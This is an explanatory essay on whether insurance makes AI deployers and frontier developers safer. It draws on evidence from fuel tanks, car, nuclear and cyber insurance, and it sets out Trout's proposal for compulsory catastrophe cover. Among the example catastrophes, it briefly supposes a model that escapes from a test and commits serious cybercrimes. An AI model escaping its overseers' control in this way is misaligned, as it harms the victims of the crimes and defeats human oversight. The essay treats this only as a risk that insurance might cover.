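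Telling deployers their scores would solve much of the problem. The riskier firms would learn that their expected loss was $3,500 and be willing to pay that much for cover. The safer firms would pay no more than $750 and could show their scores to other insurers for a better price. The informed insurer would lose most of its profit, so it would have little reason to share the scores unless customers or regulators insisted.

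Deployers might be able to work out their own scores before deciding whether to buy insurance, since Xu and colleagues published their code and any firm with suitable logs could use a similar method. If insurers did not also see the logs, this would recreate ordinary adverse selection. An insurer's own advantage may not last long. Trout and colleagues expect private claims data to lose value quickly, because records of older agents become a poor guide to new ones.

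## Evidence on whether insurance makes the insured safer

An insurer that can measure an agent's risk can charge less for a safer agent, which gives the deployer a reason to improve it. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because the insurer pays for most of the deployer's mistakes. Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about which effect is usually larger.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers act much like regulators, because they have to work out how harm happens and which precautions are worth their cost. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz answered in 2022 that insurers seldom do this well. For example, some underprice risks to win customers, and some teach policyholders to avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews the debate and notes that nobody denies that insurance sometimes reduces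 harm, though the two sides disagree about how often.

Trout defines the net effect of insurance as the harm that insurers prevent minus the harm that moral hazard causes. Insurers can prevent harm by rewarding precautions, inspecting policyholders, paying for safety research or turning careless firms away. The net effect also depends on how careful firms would have been without insurance.

### When a discount changes behaviour

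The bookkeeping firm in the first section had an expected loss of $2,000 a year and paid a premium of $3,000. Suppose reviewing unusual payments would cost the firm $1,000 a year and cut its expected loss to $500. An insurer that took the review into account would charge $750 with the same loading. The table is calculated for a risk-neutral firm.

| The firm's position | What the review saves it each year | Does it review payments? |
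|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with ample assets | $1,500 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with assets of $20,000 | $300 | No |
| Insured at $3,000 either way | Nothing | No |
| Insured at $750 with the review and $3,000 without | $2,250 | Yes |

The firm with ample assets would drop a worthwhile precaution if it bought insurance at a flat price. If the price depended on risk, the firm would keep the precaution, but it would be no safer than without insurance. The poorer firm cannot lose more than it owns, so a typical $100,000 error would cost it just $20,000. Insurance priced by risk would make this firm safer, but the firm would not buy it, because even the cheaper policy costs more than the $400 a year the firm expects to lose uninsured.

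The insurer also has to check that the review takes place. Suppose a firm can claim the discount without reviewing anything, and that the insurer catches it with probability q and then charges the full $3,000. The firm will do the review only if

q × $2,250 > $1,000

so the insurer must catch at least 44% of false claims. A yearly questionnaire is unlikely to manage that.

### Workplace deaths and leaking fuel tanks

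American workers' compensation makes employers pay for injuries at work whether or not the employer was careless. Most employers insure against the cost. A large employer's premium depends mainly on its own injury record, while a small one pays closer to the average for its trade. Viscusi (1989), working with Michael Moore, combined a national household survey from 1982 with new federal data on deaths at work. They found signs that the incentive higher premiums gave employers to improve safety outweighed any moral hazard. They estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

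The estimate comes from a statistical model because every state had a workers' compensation system by 1982, so no state could serve as a comparison. It also combines two effects, since abolishing the system would end both the insurance and the employer's duty to pay for every injury. The study is good evidence that charging employers for injuries saves lives, but weaker evidence that insured employers are safer than employers who pay the same costs directly.

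A study of underground fuel tanks has a clearer comparison. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required petrol stations to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to provide it, and these funds did not charge risky stations more than safe ones. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund, so station owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost less for tanks that were less likely to leak.

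Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, analysed 14 years of records from individual stations. After Michigan's change, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. This amounted to more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and, at an average clean-up cost of $125,000, a saving of around $400 million. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to owners closing or replacing their worst tanks before they leaked.

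Adverse selection does not easily explain this result, because every station had to have cover, and both safe and risky stations had good reason to use a subsidised state fund where one existed. Studies of voluntary insurance rarely have this advantage. Yin and colleagues give the example of Kansas banks that joined a state deposit insurance scheme. These banks failed more often than others, but researchers could not tell whether the scheme had attracted risky banks or made its members take more risks.

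When Michigan closed its fund, forecasts suggested that its clean-up problem would be worse than other states', so the reason for the closure was not that it expected fewer leaks. Some owners may have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they risked a penalty of $11,000 a day for not reporting a leak.

Premiums worked partly because stations had to pay them before anything went wrong. After a large leak, a small station could often avoid the bill by going bankrupt and closing. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines after a leak therefore do too little to make small firms careful.

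The Michigan study compares two kinds of compulsory insurance, so it measures the value of pricing by risk, not the effect of being insured. The main precaution was also easy to verify, because an inspector can establish what a tank is made of and the material doesn't change. Reviewing payments is harder to verify, because a bookkeeper can stop doing it the day after an inspection.

### Car insurance and road deaths

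The best-known evidence that insurance increases harm comes from drivers. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, studied the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory or passed no-fault laws, which limit a driver's liability for an accident. They used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate changes in insurance unrelated to how dangerous the roads already were, and found that more insurance led to more deaths.

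They also estimated that no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6%. That figure measures the effect of reduced liability, not of compulsory insurance. NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the research, gives about 10% for the same laws. It suggests that drivers with less to lose may go a little faster, wear seat belts less, keep older cars without airbags, or drive more.

The amount of compulsory cover may matter too. *On the Road Again* compares American states from 1982 to 2006 and finds that increases in minimum cover were associated with higher death rates, after adjusting for other differences. However, states might have raised their minimums because accidents were already becoming more serious. The evidence on no-fault laws is also mixed. Trout cites a large RAND review from 2010 that found no conclusive evidence of more accidents in no-fault states.

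Drivers and petrol stations may have responded differently because insurers had different information about them. Car insurers knew about a driver's past accidents but not how fast the driver was going. Drivers who volunteered to be monitored by an American insurer drove more safely while the monitoring device was in their car.

Studies of compulsory insurance could also miss some of the ways car insurers improve safety. Trout, Dattani and Kvist point out in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers founded a research institute in 1959 that later rated how well cars protect people in crashes and lobbied for airbags. Safer cars are sold in every state, so comparing states would not reveal this benefit.

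An insurer can confirm that an AI agent has a low payment ceiling and ask for notice if it changes, so the ceiling is comparable to a better fuel tank in a car. Careful human review, like careful driving, is harder to verify. Insurance is therefore more likely to encourage low payment ceilings than careful review.

### Anaesthesia and nuclear power

Supporters of insurance as a form of regulation often cite anaesthesia and nuclear power. Both became much safer while insurers were involved, but neither case has a comparison group like Michigan's neighbours.

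The Closed Claims Project pooled data from anaesthesia malpractice claims to learn what had gone wrong. Trout and colleagues credit it with better practices that helped to cut deaths sharply and made insurance easier to obtain. But hospitals were also buying better monitors, and drugs and training were improving, so nobody can say how many of the lives saved were due to the project. Any effect it had came from sharing information, which insurers can do even if they charge every doctor the same.

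Nuclear insurers are more directly involved in safety. American Nuclear Insurers, which insures nuclear plants against liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the results. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90% while output per plant has risen, and credits insurers with a good part of the improvement.

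However, federal regulators were inspecting the same plants, operators gained decades of experience, and they set up their own safety organisation after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers had already been covering American reactors for more than 20 years by then, so their involvement did not guarantee safety.

Insurers have a better record on pricing. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the estimate in a government report was once in 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, those rates would mean one incident every four years and one every 200 years, respectively. The insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude, but accurate pricing does not show that premiums made operators more careful.

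### What cyber insurers did for security

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to learn which security measures worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that this did not happen. Insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saw little change in its premium.

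Part of the problem was that insurers relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Insurers that wanted to inspect more closely risked losing business. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep their checks light.

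Insurers also learned less from claims than officials had expected. After an attack, an insurer often provides lawyers to manage the investigation. These lawyers may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because people suing the company could use the record as evidence. The company may then owe less in damages, but neither it nor the insurer learns how to prevent the next attack.

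Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do no better, because companies have little reason to report AI failures, the technology changes quickly, and experts do not agree on which safeguards work best. They make exceptions for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and may become common enough to study. For most other AI risks, they would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports.

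They argue mainly from how insurers behave. This gives good reasons to expect insurance to have a small effect on security, but they do not compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, sometimes with help from cloud companies, and they broadly agree on a few security measures that customers must have. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers probably did speed its adoption, although software companies and regulators were pressing for it too. Wider use of a safeguard is only indirect evidence that attacks became less frequent or less damaging.

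Trout also argues that even crude prices can reduce harm by discouraging excessive use. If the bookkeeper's insurer charges by volume, the $3,000 premium comes to 30 cents a payment, so the firm will have its staff handle any payment on which the agent saves less than that. But a firm that reviews unusual payments also pays 30 cents, though a price based on its own risk would be 7.5 cents. The crude price discourages safe and unsafe use equally and gives firms no reason to start reviewing payments.

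Cyber insurance has been profitable in most years, which Trout offers as evidence that simple measures such as company size can predict total claims well enough. This is an answer to the worry that AI insurers will go bankrupt, but not to Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint, because an insurer can predict its total claims accurately without preventing any of them.

Both sides agree that the law affects what insurers do. If liability is unclear, an insurer may gain more from spending on lawyers than on safety engineers. Trout therefore favours disclosure rules and, for catastrophes, liability without proof of fault. Insurers have even less influence where nobody is liable. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments that the Institute for Law & AI published on a California report on frontier AI, warns that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear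 the cost of their harms unless the law holds them liable.

### Which failures insurance could correct

Trout's 2025 article tries to explain why insurers prevent harm in some industries and not in others. Insurance can make firms safer only if something is already making them too careless. For example, a judgment-proof firm takes too little care because it does not expect to pay for all the damage it causes. Trout thinks this applies to smaller AI developers but not to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, each of which could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that insurers will cover for any one company.

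Other problems affect rich developers too:

- **Shared research.** A developer that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use the results.
- **Shared reputation.** A disaster caused by one developer could turn the public against all of them, but each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it.
- **Competition.** A developer that slows down to make a model safer may lose its place in the market.
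- **Overconfidence.** Founders of young companies tend to be optimistic, and people often treat a very small chance of disaster as no chance at all.
- **Expected rescue.** A company may take more risk if it thinks the government would pay for a catastrophe.

An insurer with many customers can correct some of these problems because it benefits when any of them becomes safer. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would cut the expected liability of each of five developers by $4 million. No developer would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all five would expect to save $20 million in claims, so it would have good reason to fund the project.

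Whether an insurer takes such opportunities depends on how much it has at stake. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. An insurer entering a new market usually prefers to sell small policies and learn the risk from claims. It can't learn about catastrophic risks this way because the first claim might ruin it, so it has to study them in advance.

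Competition can weaken insurers' incentive to prevent losses. If an insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price the next year. Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers spend more on prevention. However, courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry. A monopoly insurer might therefore prefer that no policyholder adopt better safeguards, because if one did, the others could look negligent. Trout sees this as another reason for liability without proof of fault.

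Mutual insurers have the best record of making policyholders safer, because the policyholders own the insurer, gain directly from lower claims and can put pressure on one another. Even sceptics such as Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses.

Studies of pollution insurance broadly fit Trout's account. Trout reads them as showing that insurance for small, frequent pollution had little benefit or made matters worse, while insurance for oil spills and leaking tanks reduced harm.

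This account gives little reason to expect that insurance will make most deployers of AI agents safer. A bookkeeping agent's errors are fairly small, they harm customers who can take their business elsewhere, and the policy is too small to justify sending an engineer to visit. Trout expects insurance to have less effect on accidents of this kind. In their article, Trout, Dattani and Kvist are more hopeful about companies that sell AI products, because business customers may insist on insurance, and insurers can then require safeguards. That incentive depends on what customers demand, and it is strongest for sellers trying to win large contracts.

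### Compulsory cover for frontier developers

Trout concludes that insurance could do most good for catastrophes caused by the developers of the most advanced models. Examples include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that escapes from a test and commits serious cybercrimes. Overconfident developers would buy too little of this cover, and insurers would rather not sell it, so Trout wants governments to make it compulsory. The design of the requirement matters a great deal:

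| | The design Trout warns against | The design Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Which harms | Many kinds, mostly small, with catastrophes easy to exclude | Named catastrophes that insurers may not exclude |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Independent insurers with high financial ratings |

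Under the first design, insurers would probably compete on price and make little effort to study the risk. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives. A captive might hold enough money to pay victims, but it would not be independent of the developer that owned it, and it would not share research costs with rivals.

Ordinary insurers might refuse to take part in the second design. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects the supply of cover to fail somewhere above $500 million.

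Trout proposes that developers form a mutual and insure one another, as nuclear operators did for some of their risks. Developers could lend the mutual engineers, and it would return any surplus to its members. If developers would not cooperate, the government could force insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would probably charge more than a mutual.

A mutual this small could not spread the cost of a disaster very widely. If five members split a $2 billion claim equally, each would owe $400 million. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for rare catastrophes and argues that the main benefit would be prevention, since each member would have a strong reason to watch the others.

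The mutual would also face adverse selection. If it charged every member the same premium, the safest developer would subsidize the most reckless one. The law could stop the safest developer from leaving, but the arrangement would still be unfair. Trout notes that compulsory cover may do little good if cautious buyers are already the most eager to insure. It could then just move money from cautious firms to overconfident ones.

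AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes an alternative in which regulators require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Because the money is already set aside, victims would not depend on an insurer's solvency. A riskier developer would have to pay investors more, if investors could judge the risk. But investors who each hold a small share of a bond have less reason than a specialised insurer to inspect the developer.

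Trout, now a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, finished the research before joining, and the company did not pay for it.

### Objections to the proposal

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price one developer's risk accurately. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Trout hopes that a mutual could borrow these experts, but they would be judging their own employers or their employers' competitors. An insurer could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring particular safeguards instead of calculating a discount for each one, though it would still have to know which safeguards work.

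Insurers' past success with rare disasters also has limits. Trout finds that insurers price these disasters fairly well when they know they are covering them, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with dangers they had not considered, including the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout proposes that insurers search regularly for new kinds of AI disaster, which might reduce surprises but could not eliminate them.

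Another worry is that insurers would lobby to limit developers' liability, which would reduce claims without making anyone safer. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts sometimes award more against an insured defendant, and that one study found insurers had surprisingly little influence on American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s. These points are less reassuring about a mutual, because its owners would be a few very rich companies that wanted the same limits and could lobby for them through it.

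Private inspectors could also lead governments to think they need none of their own. Schwarcz and Wolff think this happened in cybersecurity. The United States did not pass a broad law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the meeting on cyber insurance, and they blame the delay partly on the belief that insurers would collect the data. Trout replies that insurers sometimes help bring about regulation, as they did when they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Both accounts are plausible, and a government would not have to choose between them if it required incident reports from the start. All three writers welcome the disclosure rules in California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

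### Incentives and the stability of the pool

Michigan's old fund kept safe and risky petrol stations in the same pool by charging them the same price and using public money to keep that price low. It also gave owners no reason to replace bad tanks. The private market that followed rewarded owners for having safer tanks, and the safest stations stayed in it because federal law required all stations to have cover. The Massachusetts health mandate also brought lower-risk people into a pool, but compulsory cover alone does not reward anyone for reducing risk.

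A flat price does the most harm when it ignores risk factors that policyholders can change. Health insurers can ignore age without weakening incentives to reduce risk, because people cannot change their age. Deployers choose what their AI agents may do and who reviews the work, so an insurer that ignores these choices in its pricing gives up most of its influence over safety.

Insurers can compromise by passing on only part of the difference in risk. Suppose half of the bookkeeping firms review unusual payments and half do not, and the insurer charges them about $1,310 and $2,440 instead of $750 and $3,000. Firms without a review then get a subsidy, but starting one would still save them $1,125 in premiums, which is enough if the review costs $1,000. A firm for which it costs $1,400 would not start one, although the review would prevent $1,500 of losses. A firm that does review its payments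 pays more than twice its expected loss and may leave.

A firm that drops its insurance still has good reason to be careful only if it has ample assets, since it will then pay for its own mistakes.

Exclusions can also keep careful firms out of the insurance pool. CSIS describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", because many businesses cannot do what they cannot insure. But a bookkeeper whose clients never ask for proof of cover could keep using its AI agent, and no insurer would inspect the agent or offer a lower premium for making it safer.
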